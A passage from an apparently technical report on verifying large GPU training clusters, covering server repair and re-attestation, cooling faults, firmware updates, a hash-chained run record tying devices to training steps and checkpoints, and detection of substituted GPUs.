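Hardware would cause about 7.3 interruptions a day in the example cluster. If each one took a server out of service, an average of 1.5 servers would be out with a five-hour turnaround, 22 with a three-day one, and 103 with a two-week one. An operator needs more spares than this average because failures often come in groups. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in training, and the same proportion would give the example cluster about 205. The examples below assume 64 spares in addition to the 4,096 servers in the job.

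### One server from fault to return

On day 30, a GPU in server 1,207 starts reporting memory errors that return after every restart. The table shows what happens to the server until it is ready for work again.

| Stage | What to check | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | The scheduler sends the server no more work | Time, reason, last completed step and, if the server still responds, a final attestation report |
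| A spare takes its ranks | The spare has passed a recent check | Which devices now fill the eight ranks, and the checkpoint from which the job restarts |
| Diagnosis | The GPU under test has the identity key listed for that slot | The diagnostic log, filed under the GPU's identity |
| Repair or part swap | The new part has a valid certificate chain and comes from an expected delivery | Technician, time, and the identities of the old and new parts |
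| Inventory update | No device appears in two places | New location and status of both parts |
| New policy | Someone other than the technician approves the change | Serial numbers of the new policy and the revoked one |
| Attestation | Every device in the server matches the new policy | The signed reports |
| Stress test and re-admission | The server performs normally under load and passes attestation after its last restart | Test results and the time it rejoins the spares |

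The reason for evicting a server can easily go unrecorded. Operators of Lablup's cluster kept suspect servers out of the main job by starting small sessions on them, which made them look busy. Analysts later had to compare the times of these sessions with each server's absences from the main job to learn which servers the operators had excluded on purpose. An auditor would face the same problem, and might reasonably ask what a server was doing during the 400 hours when it was neither training nor in repair.

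The inventory needs separate entries for each position and the device installed there. Cisco's *Preparing a failed switch for RMA and installing the replacement* describes a procedure in which a new physical switch takes over the old one's logical position in the network, so someone who looks only at the position would see no change. (RMA, or return merchandise authorisation, is the usual process for returning faulty hardware to its maker.) Similarly, when Microsoft's Azure platform finds a hardware fault it can't correct, it stops scheduling work on the machine, opens a ticket with the diagnostic data, and then takes the physical host out of service. The virtual machine moves to a healthy host, where every chip underneath it may be different.

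Server 1,207 should pass a check of all its devices, even though the technician was asked to replace only one GPU, because the technician had access to the whole server and may have moved two cards or reconnected one in the wrong slot. The operator should also isolate the server and record its new set of keys, as it did on delivery.

Attestation is a small part of returning the server to service. Reflection requires an acceptance test of two to two and a half hours that puts the GPUs, main processor and connections under load. *Guard* (Liu, Patni et al., 2026) describes a similar test at Amazon that takes one to two hours, and reports that short standard tests miss servers that work correctly but slowly. Acceptance tests check for faults that attestation can't detect, and a server can pass one and fail the other. The final attestation should come after the acceptance test, because the test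 may end with a restart or leave the wrong software on the server. Server 1,207 then joins the spares, because another server now holds its former ranks.

NVIDIA's Mission Control, a software suite for managing GPU clusters, automates part of this process. NVIDIA advises a complete retest after a hardware replacement. The software also compares each component's firmware version with a prepared "Source of Truth" file, which helps find missed updates. But the description mentions only version numbers, not signed measurements, and malicious firmware could report the expected version number, so the comparison doesn't replace attestation.

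Mission Control switches off its periodic health checks on a rack during repairs and firmware upgrades. This prevents needless alarms, but the operator must confirm afterwards that the checks are on again. The checks it can run just before and after each job are off by default. New users receive administrator rights by default, so an operator that wants to keep repair staff from changing the checks on their own work would have to change that setting first.

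Some repaired servers fail to return to service for administrative reasons. After a hardware replacement in Lablup's cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers couldn't join the pool and the job failed to restart for hours. Reflection's run crashed when the credentials that identified the job to other systems expired. Attestation adds similar dependencies. If the new policy for server 1,207 arrives late, the server will fail its check even though it is sound and its new GPU is genuine. At seven hardware failures a day, the software should draft each policy from the repair ticket so that staff only have to approve it.

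Repeated failures are another reason to keep a history for each device. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs. Amazon's engineers replace a server that needs attention three times in a week, and Reflection applies a two-strike rule to each type of health check. If the operator records these counts only under the server's name, a GPU moved to another server loses its failure history. Recording them under the GPU's identity key would preserve that history.

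### Overheating and coolant leaks

The three cooling faults in Meta's data are only those that stopped the job. More often, an overheated GPU carries on at a lower speed, which engineers call thermal throttling. Liu and colleagues give the temperatures and clock speeds of four GPUs:

| Temperature | Clock speed |
|---|---|
| 50°C | 1.93 GHz |
| 60°C | 1.93 GHz |
| 69°C | 1.78 GHz |
| 77°C | 1.38 GHz |

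The hottest GPU ran 28% slower than the coolest. Dust, a worn fan or uneven airflow can cause this. None of these changes the GPU's key or firmware, so the GPU will pass attestation while it slows the whole cluster. Temperature and clock speed therefore belong in the monitoring data, where an investigator can also use them to check whether a slow GPU has an innocent explanation.

How Amazon responds to a slow server depends on how much the server slows the training job. If the job still runs at full speed, Amazon keeps the server in place but watches it more closely. If the job stays about 10% slower, Amazon acts at the next checkpoint, and if it stays 20% or more slower, Amazon immediately restarts it with a different server. In a test sample, the detection method flagged 12.4% of healthy servers and missed 7.8% of bad ones. A wrongly flagged server goes through the repair process, where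 someone may open it, so the operator will have to re-attest some healthy servers.

Leaks are much more disruptive. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks use liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates on the hottest chips. NVIDIA describes sensors at several levels and recommends how the management software and the building's control system should respond to a leak.

| Location of the leak | Sensors | Response |
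|---|---|---|
| Compute or switch tray | At the cold plates and the pipes inside the tray | A compute tray's BMC starts a shutdown timer, or the management software switches off a leaking switch tray. The software also requests an inspection |
| Rack | Leak-sensing ropes and spot sensors along the pipes | The rack loses power, and the building system closes its coolant valves |
| Row of racks | At the coolant distribution unit and the building's pipes | Every rack in the row loses power, and the row's coolant unit shuts down |

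Lenovo says that one of its GPU servers also switches off when it detects a leak and won't start again until someone has dealt with the leak, but warns that both of the server's sensors may miss a small one. Lenovo's *Cooling*, which describes the settings for a server enclosure, lists a choice of "soft" or "hard" shutdown and a delay in seconds before it begins. A soft shutdown should give the operating system time to finish writing its logs, whereas a sudden loss of power may not.

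One leak can thus affect far more servers than an ordinary fault. Suppose one coolant unit in the example cluster serves 80 servers and its pump fails. The job loses 640 GPUs at once, and the 64 spare servers can't replace them all. Training can't resume until at least 16 of the affected servers are back, unless the software can run with fewer GPUs. Attesting all 640 GPUs would take about 12 minutes one after another, or nine seconds with the servers in parallel, so saving time is not a good reason to skip the check.

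Reflection reports several power events that made its entire fleet unusable, and a separate fault that took down several 72-GPU racks. After such an event, the verifier and the systems it depends on have to start before the GPU servers. Local copies of keys and policies, like Google's, would be especially useful during such a restart.

The verifier also needs a record of planned and emergency shutdowns. It should treat a missing report as a failure, but 80 servers without power will leave 640 GPU reports missing and hide a missing report from anywhere else. Marking them as "without power" keeps them out of the job and leaves other alarms visible. When the servers return, a few may fail attestation for ordinary reasons. For example, some firmware updates take effect only after a restart, so a power cut can activate an update that an engineer had prepared for the following week.

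Leak sensors also raise brief alarms. The sample records in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* contain four events of severity "large", all of which cleared within two minutes. Three came from the same tray within 21 days. The records don't show whether any coolant escaped. For suspected sensor faults, NVIDIA recommends an on-site inspection, which may involve disconnecting the power completely.

A leak alarm is a legitimate reason to open a tray, so a dishonest technician could use a false alarm as cover. The operator can compare the leak log with the maintenance log to find trays opened without an alarm or ticket. But even when there was an alarm, the technician may have done more than the ticket required, so a tray should pass the same checks after a leak inspection as after any other repair.

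### A memory repair that resembled tampering

Some repairs change the measurements of a genuine GPU. NVIDIA built a mechanism into certain Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off a faulty HBM channel by burning fuses in the chip. The repair happens during the diagnostics that precede a return. Afterwards the GPU can operate normally, so the owner doesn't have to send it back.

Switching off a channel can also make attestation fail, because it changes the GPU's physical configuration, which is one of the things the GPU measures. Driver releases before 550.127.05 did not recognise the new measurements as legitimate, so verifiers reported a mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected releases: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. In its advisory, NVIDIA says these failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends upgrading to 550.127.05 or later.

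The operator of server 1,207 would see a GPU pass attestation on day 29. On day 30, the GPU reports memory errors and a technician runs diagnostics. On day 31, it has the same identity key and a valid signature, but one or more measurements are wrong, and repeating the check gives the same result. A GPU that someone had tampered with during the repair could produce the same evidence.

This could happen often in a large cluster. If HBM caused the same share of interruptions as at Meta, the example cluster would have about 194 HBM interruptions during the run. If only one in ten of those led to a channel repair, about 19 GPUs would start to fail attestation on an affected driver, and they would fail every day until the operator upgraded the driver.

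The operator has to look outside the attestation report to distinguish the repair from an attack. The diagnostic log should name this GPU and be dated between its last successful attestation and its first failure. If there is no log, the repair does not adequately explain the failure. The operator can then test the explanation by installing a corrected driver release and attesting the GPU again. A repaired GPU should pass, and if it still fails, it needs a separate investigation.

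NVIDIA suggests that operators refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that the failures come from a known change. The advisory describes a harmless cause, but security teams can't use it to confirm that this cause applies to a specific GPU. Staff who have seen 18 harmless failures may well assume that the nineteenth is harmless too, which would help an attacker who tampered with a GPU during a memory repair.

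Adding the new measurement to that GPU's list of allowed values would also be a mistake. The alarm would stop, but the operator would have approved the GPU's current state without knowing what it was. Upgrading the driver instead lets the operator judge changes against NVIDIA's reference values rather than rely on the technician's account.

Other manufacturers may introduce similar repairs. Before adopting a new diagnostic tool, an operator can run it on one spare GPU and compare the GPU's attestation reports from before and after. The operator can also ask the manufacturer whether any repair procedure changes measurements, certificates or keys.

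### Returned and retired parts

Parts leave and re-enter a large cluster continually. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If these percentages refer to servers, the example cluster would have 82 to 205 server failures a month.

The first document in a part's repair history is usually a diagnostic log. In its *RMA Process* (2023), NVIDIA asks customers to run its field diagnostic and include the log file with a return request. It accepts only failures that occur while the GPU's memory error correction is on. A pass indicates that the GPU is in good condition and that the problem may be in the software. The operator will probably put such a GPU back into stock, but should keep the log and a record of the suspected fault in case the GPU later causes errors in another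 server.

A GPU keeps its device identity key when it leaves the building, so as soon as a technician removes one, the operator should mark it as out of service and revoke the policy that lists it. Otherwise the GPU could answer an attestation request from somewhere else while the inventory still placed it in its old server.

The GPU that comes back from repair may be the original or a different one of the same model. The box and paperwork may not show which, but the operator can tell by checking the GPU's key against its records. If the key matches the old entry, the operator can continue that GPU's history. If the key is new, the operator should enrol the GPU as it would any new delivery, preferably after the manufacturer has supplied the expected identity through a separate channel. Either way, the operator can no longer rely on earlier attestation results, because the GPU was outside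 its control for days or weeks and may have passed through several companies.

A retired GPU will still pass as genuine, because NVIDIA has no reason to revoke a working GPU's certificate when its owner sells it. The operator therefore has to remove the GPU from its own list of accepted devices. If the operator runs its own certificate service, it should also revoke the certificate it issued to that GPU, along with any credentials belonging to a retired server.

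But it should keep the retired GPU's entry. If the GPU worked on the first 40 days of a run, its public key and certificates are needed to check the reports it signed then. A status of "retired on day 41" keeps the old evidence usable and makes any new evidence from the GPU unacceptable.

### Firmware updates during a run

Operators prefer not to change software during a training run. Reflection, for example, prepares a fixed release of its own software for each launch. But a 90-day run is long enough for serious problems to emerge. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of SSD failures to a firmware bug that made the drives read-only. A security flaw may be equally urgent, and attestation itself can be the reason for an update, as it was in the HBM repair.

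During a firmware update, some servers run the old release and others the new, so both sets of reference values are valid somewhere in the cluster. The simplest approach is to let the verifier accept either set on any server, but then it can't detect when someone returns an updated server to the old release. An attacker could exploit a flaw in that release until the update ends.

Policies for individual machines avoid this problem. When server 1,207 leaves the job for its update, the operator revokes its old policy and issues one that allows only the new release. The old firmware then fails attestation on that server but still passes on server 1,208. The operator should also set a date after which no policy may allow the old release, so that it doesn't stay in use indefinitely on a forgotten spare.

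The verifier must also keep the values in each set together, as with the switch tray's BMC and FPGA. NVIDIA supplies one signed CoRIM file for a bundle that includes a GB200 rack's GPU, FPGA and start-up firmware. The verifier should compare the whole server with either the old file or the new one. If it accepted any value found in either file, a server whose update stopped halfway could pass with a combination that NVIDIA may never have tested.

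Updating the whole cluster during one planned stop keeps the period with two valid sets short, but gives up the protection of a gradual rollout. Updating 64 servers at a time, as in the earlier example, would take 64 batches. If each batch required its own 10-minute restart, the job would lose almost 11 hours, about 0.5% of the run.

The operator can avoid most of that loss by updating servers during interruptions that would happen anyway. With 64 updated and attested spares ready, the scheduler can swap them for 64 servers that still run the old firmware whenever a failure forces the job to restart. Engineers then update the removed servers, which become the spares for the next swap. At 9.4 interruptions a day, the whole cluster could have new firmware in about a week. It might take longer, because some spares would have to replace failed servers and each batch has to finish its tests before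 the next swap.

For an urgent security fix, a week may be too long to wait, and a planned stop is probably worth the lost training time. Reflection stopped its run for a planned relaunch before the last 20% of the training steps and installed several fixes together. The share of time spent on useful training rose from 73.2% before the relaunch to 92.3% after it. The fixes were mainly to software and monitoring, but a similar relaunch would also be a convenient time to update firmware and attest every device again.

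New firmware could also change how a GPU performs its calculations. Whenever Reflection changes its numerical software or moves between clusters, it compares the training results before and after. An operator could do the same with a few updated servers before the first exchange. Attestation would confirm that all of them had loaded the new release, but the operator would have to compare results to find out whether the release was safe to use in the middle of a run.

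## Recording which accelerators trained the model

Daily checks over a 90-day run on the example cluster produce almost three million attestation reports, but none of them contain information about a training job. To find out which GPUs ran steps 40,000 to 50,000, the operator needs a run record, a log that links ranks and training steps to verified devices.

There appears to be no published format for such a record. Several groups have published logs of training steps, but these identify the data and the model, not the hardware. The design below is therefore an illustration, built mostly from published parts.

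### Four links from a chip to a checkpoint

The record has to connect a device's key to a server slot, the slot to a rank, the rank to a range of steps, and those steps to a checkpoint.

| Link | Source of the evidence | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Device key to server slot | Attestation report and the server's policy | Someone who controls the policies, or who moves a GPU and forwards requests to it |
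| Slot to rank | Scheduler and training software | Someone who controls either of them |
| Rank to steps | The job's log of completed steps, failures and restarts | Someone who controls the training software or its logs |
| Steps to checkpoint | Hash of each checkpoint | Someone who controls the program that saves and hashes it |

The GPU signs evidence only for the first link. The other three depend on ordinary software, which is another reason to attest the servers as well as the GPUs.

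Ranks can change even when nobody touches the hardware. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training library, the processes on a server may get a different range of ranks after a restart. A list from the first day could therefore be wrong after the first failure. The operator can either fix each server's ranks or write a new list at every restart. With 850 interruptions, the new lists would contain about 28 million entries in total, or 28 GB at an assumed 1 KB each, which is practical to store.

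Some ranks may also be empty for a while, as when Meta's newer system continues training without a failed copy of the model. Each copy occupies thousands of GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues. If the example cluster held eight copies on 4,096 GPUs each and one was offline for ten minutes, about 30 steps would contain no work from 4,096 of the ranks. The record therefore has to show which ranks took part in each step.

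The verifier can tie a report to a rank through the nonce. Instead of sending a random number r on its own, it can send

n = H(r ‖ run ‖ launch ‖ rank)

and keep r. The GPU signs n without knowing how the verifier made it. Anyone who later has r and the other values can recalculate n and confirm that the verifier requested this report for this rank. Nobody can then reuse the report for a different rank. The report still doesn't show that the GPU went on to do that rank's work.

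### An entry in the run record

An operator who can only add to the log can't later add a GPU's last step to its opening entry, so the design uses four types of entry. An opening entry records that a GPU has taken a rank, and a closing entry records that it has left. A checkpoint entry contains the hash of a saved checkpoint, and a rollback entry records that the job has returned to an earlier checkpoint. The table shows an opening entry.

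| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and type | 34,714, opening | Reveals missing entries |
| Time | Day 12, 04:31 UTC | Comparison with maintenance logs |
| Run and launch | Run 7, launch 114 | Separates one restart from the next |
| Rank | 4,899 | Identifies the place in the job |
| Device | Hash of the GPU's public identity key | Identifies the chip wherever it moves |
| Location | Server 4,130, slot 3 | Comparison with the inventory |
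| Attestation | Hash of the signed report, and r | Leads to the stored evidence |
| Policy | Serial number of the server's policy | Shows which devices the operator expected |
| Software | Hash of the training program and its settings | Needed to repeat the calculation |
| First step | 41,101 | Start of the GPU's work at this rank |
| Starting checkpoint | Hash of the checkpoint from step 41,100 | Shows which state the GPU loaded |
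| Previous entry | Hash of entry 34,713 | Makes later changes visible |
| Signature | Made by the recording service | Shows who wrote the entry |

The software field matters if someone later wants to repeat part of the run. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, notes that the order of additions and other arithmetic details can differ between types of accelerator, which makes exact repetition difficult. Each GPU's inventory entry should therefore include its model.

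### A GPU fails at step 41,200

GPU A, in slot 3 of server 612, has held rank 4,899 since the start of the run. It fails during step 41,200, and the latest checkpoint is from step 41,100. The scheduler removes server 612 and gives its eight ranks to a spare, server 4,130, where GPU B takes rank 4,899. All ranks reload the checkpoint and repeat the 99 steps completed since then. The log contains these entries for rank 4,899 and for the job as a whole:

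| Entry | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | Opening | GPU A takes rank 4,899 at step 1 |
| 34,701 | Checkpoint | Hash of the checkpoint from step 41,100 |
| 34,705 | Closing | GPU A leaves after completing step 41,199; reason: hardware fault |
| 34,710 | Rollback | The job returns to step 41,100 and discards steps 41,101 to 41,199 |
| 34,714 | Opening | GPU B takes rank 4,899 at step 41,101 |
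| 34,719 | Checkpoint | Hash of the checkpoint from step 41,200 |

Someone reading the log two years later can tell that both GPUs performed step 41,150 at rank 4,899, but that only GPU B's work on that step went into the finished model. GPU A contributed to steps 1 to 41,100. If engineers discover that GPU B gave wrong results from the beginning, the reader can also identify the step 41,100 checkpoint as the last one GPU B could not have affected. Every later checkpoint is suspect because GPUs exchange their changes at every step, so an error at one rank can spread to the whole model.

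The log also shows how well attestation covers those steps. If GPU A last passed a check at step 38,000, the evidence is weaker for the next 3,100 steps that went into the finished model, because it depends on the firmware staying in place until a reset and on the server's logs showing no reset.

### Making later changes visible

Someone can remove, edit or regenerate ordinary logs after training without leaving a trace, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out. A hash chain makes this harder. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

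h_t = H(h_(t−1) ‖ e_t)

where e_t is the content of entry t. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a chain for a log of step numbers, the documents used in each step, test results and hashes of the model's parameters. If someone changes the device in entry 4,900, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it.

The example run would need only about 48,000 entries with fixed ranks, so the operator could alter the log and recalculate the whole chain on an ordinary computer in less than a second. To prevent this from going unnoticed, somebody outside the operator's control has to hold a recent hash. This could be an auditor, a customer or a timestamping service, and *Fine-Grained Traceability* uses a blockchain. The outside party receives only 32 bytes at a time, which don't reveal the log's contents.

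An insider can still rewrite the record of any steps run since the operator last sent out a hash. That is up to 4,320 steps if the operator sends one hash a day, or about 100 if it sends one at every checkpoint. Hashing at every checkpoint would produce 3,888 hashes over the run, which would take up only 124 KB.

The recording service's signing key needs protection too. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a new key for every record. The service derives each key from a hash of the previous one, and each record contains the public key for the next. A thief who steals key 5,000 can calculate key 5,001 but not key 4,999, and so can forge later records but not earlier ones. An operator that secretly keeps its old keys could still forge earlier records, so the outside copy is still necessary.

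To check a single attestation report against a chain, the reader needs every later entry up to the hash held outside. A Merkle tree gives a much shorter proof. The operator hashes each of the 32,768 reports from one round of checks, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 16,384 hashes. After 15 of these pairing steps, one hash remains, called the root, and the operator adds it to the run record.

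Suppose the reports are ordered by rank, starting at 0, and an auditor wants to confirm that the tree includes the report for rank 4,899.

1. The operator supplies the report and 15 hashes, one from each level below the root.
2. The auditor hashes the report and joins the result to the supplied hash for rank 4,898. The hash of this pair is number 2,449 on the next level.
3. The auditor joins that to the supplied hash for number 2,448, which gives number 1,224 on the level above, and continues in the same way.
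4. After 15 joins, the auditor compares the result with the root held outside.

With SHA-256, each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 480 bytes. Doubling the cluster's size would add only one hash. The fixed order also prevents the operator from using one tree to present two different reports for the same rank.

### False entries

A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. Suppose an unverified GPU does the work at rank 4,899 while GPU B sits idle. If the recording service logs GPU B's identity and attaches a valid report from it, every hash and signature will be correct. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges the same limit in its own log, whose checks don't verify that the training was done correctly.

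The log also can't reveal a second training job that nobody recorded. An operator could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, but those people can discover this by comparing the hashes they hold.

The operator can make the record harder to falsify by having different systems sign different parts of it. The verifier could sign the attestation results, the scheduler could sign the rank assignments, and the storage system could sign the checkpoint hashes, with different staff in charge of each system. A false entry would then have to agree with the records from all three.

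Sending out hashes promptly also helps, because a dishonest operator then has to commit to a false record before knowing which facts will be embarrassing. If GPU B is found on day 80 to have damaged the model, the operator can no longer attribute GPU B's steps from day 12 to a different GPU.

### Hashing the checkpoints

The last link requires a hash of every checkpoint. At an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's working values, a checkpoint of a two-trillion-parameter model takes up 28 TB. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of 8.6 GB. At that speed, one process would need more than 23 hours to hash the 28 TB checkpoint, but the job saves a new one every 33 minutes.

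Dividing the hashing among many processors solves most of this problem. If each copy of the model occupies 4,096 GPUs, each GPU's share is about 6.8 GB, which an ordinary processor could hash in 21 seconds. A Merkle tree can then combine the 4,096 hashes into one root for the checkpoint entry.

*Sentry* speeds up the hashing by doing it on the GPU, where the model already is. Thousands of threads each hash a block of 8,192 bytes, and the GPU combines the results in a Merkle tree. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL. If the 26 seconds was measured with the same hash function as that gain, the GPU needed about a tenth of a second. The GPU hashing used only 54 MB of extra memory, and signing a single hash took about 9 milliseconds. Four different GPU models gave identical hashes, so someone who verifies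 a checkpoint years later won't need the original hardware.

Gan and Ghodsi tested one GPU at a time. Their system also signs the checkpoint with the developer's key, not the GPU's, so the signature doesn't show which GPU held the checkpoint.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar system from Intel Labs for models split across several GPUs. Each GPU hashes its own part of the model, and a shared Merkle tree combines the hashes. The paper states that this cuts verification time for a typical 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. It also mentions a time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is more than ten times as fast as Gan and Ghodsi's best result implies, so an operator should measure the speed on its own GPUs before relying on that figure.

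The Intel design is meant to include hardware attestation of the hashing, but this depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a protected virtual machine to devices such as GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara describe TDX Connect as a future capability and leave multi-server systems to future work. Neither project demonstrates hashing in a multi-server run, though the calculation above suggests that speed would not be the main obstacle.

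Ideally, the GPU would hash its share of the model and sign the result with its own key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called this on-chip weight logging and estimated in June 2025 that it was one to five years away. Today, an operator can put a checkpoint's hash in the nonce of an ordinary attestation request, but the signed response doesn't show that the GPU held those weights in memory, because the GPU signs any nonce it receives.

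### Binding attestation to the training itself

The hardware can instead sign a statement about the training operation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this on one server with one H100 GPU, where Intel's TDX technology protects the virtual machine that runs the training program. The procedure has five steps.

1. Someone requests a training run and supplies the inputs and a challenge, which serves the same purpose as a nonce.
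2. The protected virtual machine hashes the model's design, the settings and the training data as it reads them.
3. It trains the model on the GPU and obtains the GPU's attestation result.
4. It hashes the finished model.
5. The processor's attestation system signs these hashes together with the challenge and the measurement of the virtual machine.

A reader can then use one signed statement to check that known software produced this model from this data on a machine with an attested GPU. For a run on a single GPU, that statement would replace most of the links in the run record.

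The data requires a special hash. A large dataset may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from a disk that an attacker may control. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the results together:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here b is a record joined to its index number, h(b) is the hash of b, and M_b is the number of times b appears. The multiplication is modulo a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, but altering a record or swapping the index numbers of two records changes it.

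The cost depends mainly on where the data is. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, in both ways:

| Location of the data | Total time | Hashing | Attestation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | 401.65 minutes | 2.27 seconds | 1.11 seconds | 0.014% |
| Disk | 425.03 minutes | 23.86 minutes | 0.96 seconds | 5.61% |

The percentages compare PAL\*M with training on the same protected machine, so they leave out the cost of the protection itself.

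PAL\*M doesn't yet cover training runs that span multiple servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could prove which part of the data it used, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work. Such proofs are difficult because every server's result depends on what it receives from the others at each step, so the connections need protection too. PAL\*M also excludes physical attacks such as swapping a GPU, which a cluster owner would particularly want to detect.

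Current hardware protects only some of those connections. Blackwell encrypts the traffic between the GPUs in a server. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tested a server with Blackwell B300 GPUs, reports that a tenant can't yet include the switches' management software or routing tables in the attestation evidence. The paper leaves the network between servers for later study.

*C8s* (2026) could supply part of the record. It adapts Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on many servers, so that each server combines its processor and GPU evidence into one report for a central service to verify. The training software would still have to supply the ranks and steps.

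Liu and Sharma's system records a fingerprint of the model before and after every training step, along with hashes of the data, and repeats a random 1% of steps to check them. For a model with two billion parameters on two GPUs, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to memory use. With 19% overhead, a 90-day run would take about 107 days. The log includes measurements of the recording software but doesn't identify the GPUs.

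*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) makes a similar trade-off for older GPUs. A protected program on the main processor recalculates a sample of the GPU's steps and issues a certificate for the final model. An operator could combine either method with a run record, which would identify the devices.

### What to keep, and for how long

The evidence about the devices takes little storage compared with the checkpoints. The table assumes that each attestation report and its certificates take 20 KB in total, that checks run daily, and that each checkpoint has one set of hashes.

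| Material | Size for the 90-day run | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | About 48 MB | As long as anyone uses the model or may ask about it |
| Attestation reports and certificates | About 59 GB | As long as the run record |
| Reference values, policies and revocation responses | Probably a few gigabytes | As long as the run record |
| Hashes of every part of every checkpoint | About 510 MB | As long as the run record |
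| All 3,888 checkpoints | About 109 PB | A selection only |

The operator should keep its own copies of NVIDIA's reference files with the signed reports, because NVIDIA may stop publishing the files for an old release.

Once the operator deletes a checkpoint, its hash can still confirm a surviving copy, but no one can repeat the training steps from the hash alone. *SciCheck* (2026) offers a way to choose which checkpoints to keep. The trainer first publishes a Merkle root for all the checkpoints in one pass through the data. A random number generated afterward, such as the next hash on a blockchain, then determines which segments will be checked. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. A dishonest trainer can't arrange to keep only honestly trained segments, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will be selected.

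### Checking old signatures

Certificates expire, and manufacturers revoke them when someone steals a key. An old signature still verifies mathematically after either event, but software that checks certificates will normally reject it. Anyone checking the signature later has to determine whether the certificate was valid when the GPU signed, and the operator's own clock is poor evidence of the signing time. Spoczynski and Melara list both key theft and manipulated timestamps among the threats to signed models.

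The root held by an outside party shows the latest date on which the reports in its tree could have been signed. Suppose an auditor receives a root in January, a thief steals one GPU's attestation key in March, and NVIDIA revokes the certificate in June. The thief can sign a false report with a January date, but can't add it to the tree that produced the auditor's root. The GPU's reports in that tree therefore remain credible. Reports that first appear between March and June are doubtful, even though the certificate was still valid then. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the reader has to assume the earliest plausible date.

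The operator should also store the signed response from NVIDIA's revocation service with each report. The response shows that the certificate had not been revoked at the time of the check, which a reader may no longer be able to confirm with NVIDIA.

The earliest date the GPU could have signed is harder to establish, because whoever reads the evidence later didn't choose the nonce. For this case, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a challenge based on a timestamp, but an operator could predict a future timestamp and collect the signature early. Including an unpredictable public value in the nonce, such as a blockchain hash from that day, would prevent this. The GPU must then have signed after that value appeared and before the auditor received the root.

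The cryptography may also weaken. If a future computer can forge the GPUs' signatures, the old reports remain credible as long as the hash function is sound, because a forger can't insert anything into an old tree. If the hash function starts to look weak, the operator should rehash the whole archive with a stronger one and give the new root to an outside party before anyone can break the old function.

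## Detecting substituted or tampered hardware

The run record identifies each GPU by its key, so it is accurate only if the chip in the slot holds that key and is the product the operator bought. The table lists ways the hardware can differ from the record, assuming that each GPU answers its own attestation requests, which isn't always true.

| What is in the slot | Manufacturer's certificate check | What catches it |
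|---|---|---|
| A counterfeit, or an old card with a false label, that has no certified key | Fails | The certificate check |
| A genuine GPU of a lower grade | Passes | The reported model, compared with the order |
| A genuine GPU of the right model, but not the recorded one | Passes | The operator's list of individual devices |
| The right GPU with old firmware | Passes | The operator's list of approved releases |
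| The right GPU with altered firmware | Usually passes | Measurements, compared with reference values |
| The right GPU on a board with an added component | Passes | Physical inspection |
| A chip that someone altered before the factory installed its key | Passes | No attestation check |

A dishonest supplier can get past the certificate check by selling a genuine but cheaper GPU as a better one. The `hwmodel` field should reveal this, but the driver manifest in the earlier example is named after a chip (GH100), not a particular card, so a buyer should test whether the field distinguishes two products that use the same chip. If it doesn't, checking the amount of memory and running a speed test probably will.

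An attacker might add a small device that reads the signals between the main processor and the GPU. The device has no key and sends no report, and it doesn't change the GPU's report.

### A genuine GPU that isn't the recorded one

Suppose a technician steals the GPU in slot 5 of server 1,207 and replaces it with a GPU of the same model that has spent years in another company's cluster. The verifier checks the replacement as follows.

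1. The certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root key, and NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates.
2. The signature is valid and the report contains the right nonce.
3. The model and firmware releases are the approved ones, and every measurement matches.
4. The identity key differs from the one on the operator's list for slot 5.

A verifier that stops after step 3 will pass the GPU. NVIDIA can't do step 4 for the operator, because it doesn't know which GPU belongs in that slot. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes a similar check for cloud customers, who can use a serial number to confirm that their workload is running on the machine they were promised.

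The operator can then look up the unexpected key in its own records, which often narrows down what happened.

| Where the records list the key | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Another slot in the cluster | Someone swapped two GPUs, or recorded only one of two moves |
| Spare stock | Someone made a repair without recording it |
| Retired, or away for repair | The GPU came back without going through enrolment |
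| Nowhere | The GPU came from outside, and the recorded one may be stolen |

The list has to give a position for each key, because a plain list of 32,768 accepted keys would reveal the technician's replacement but not a swap of two listed GPUs.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

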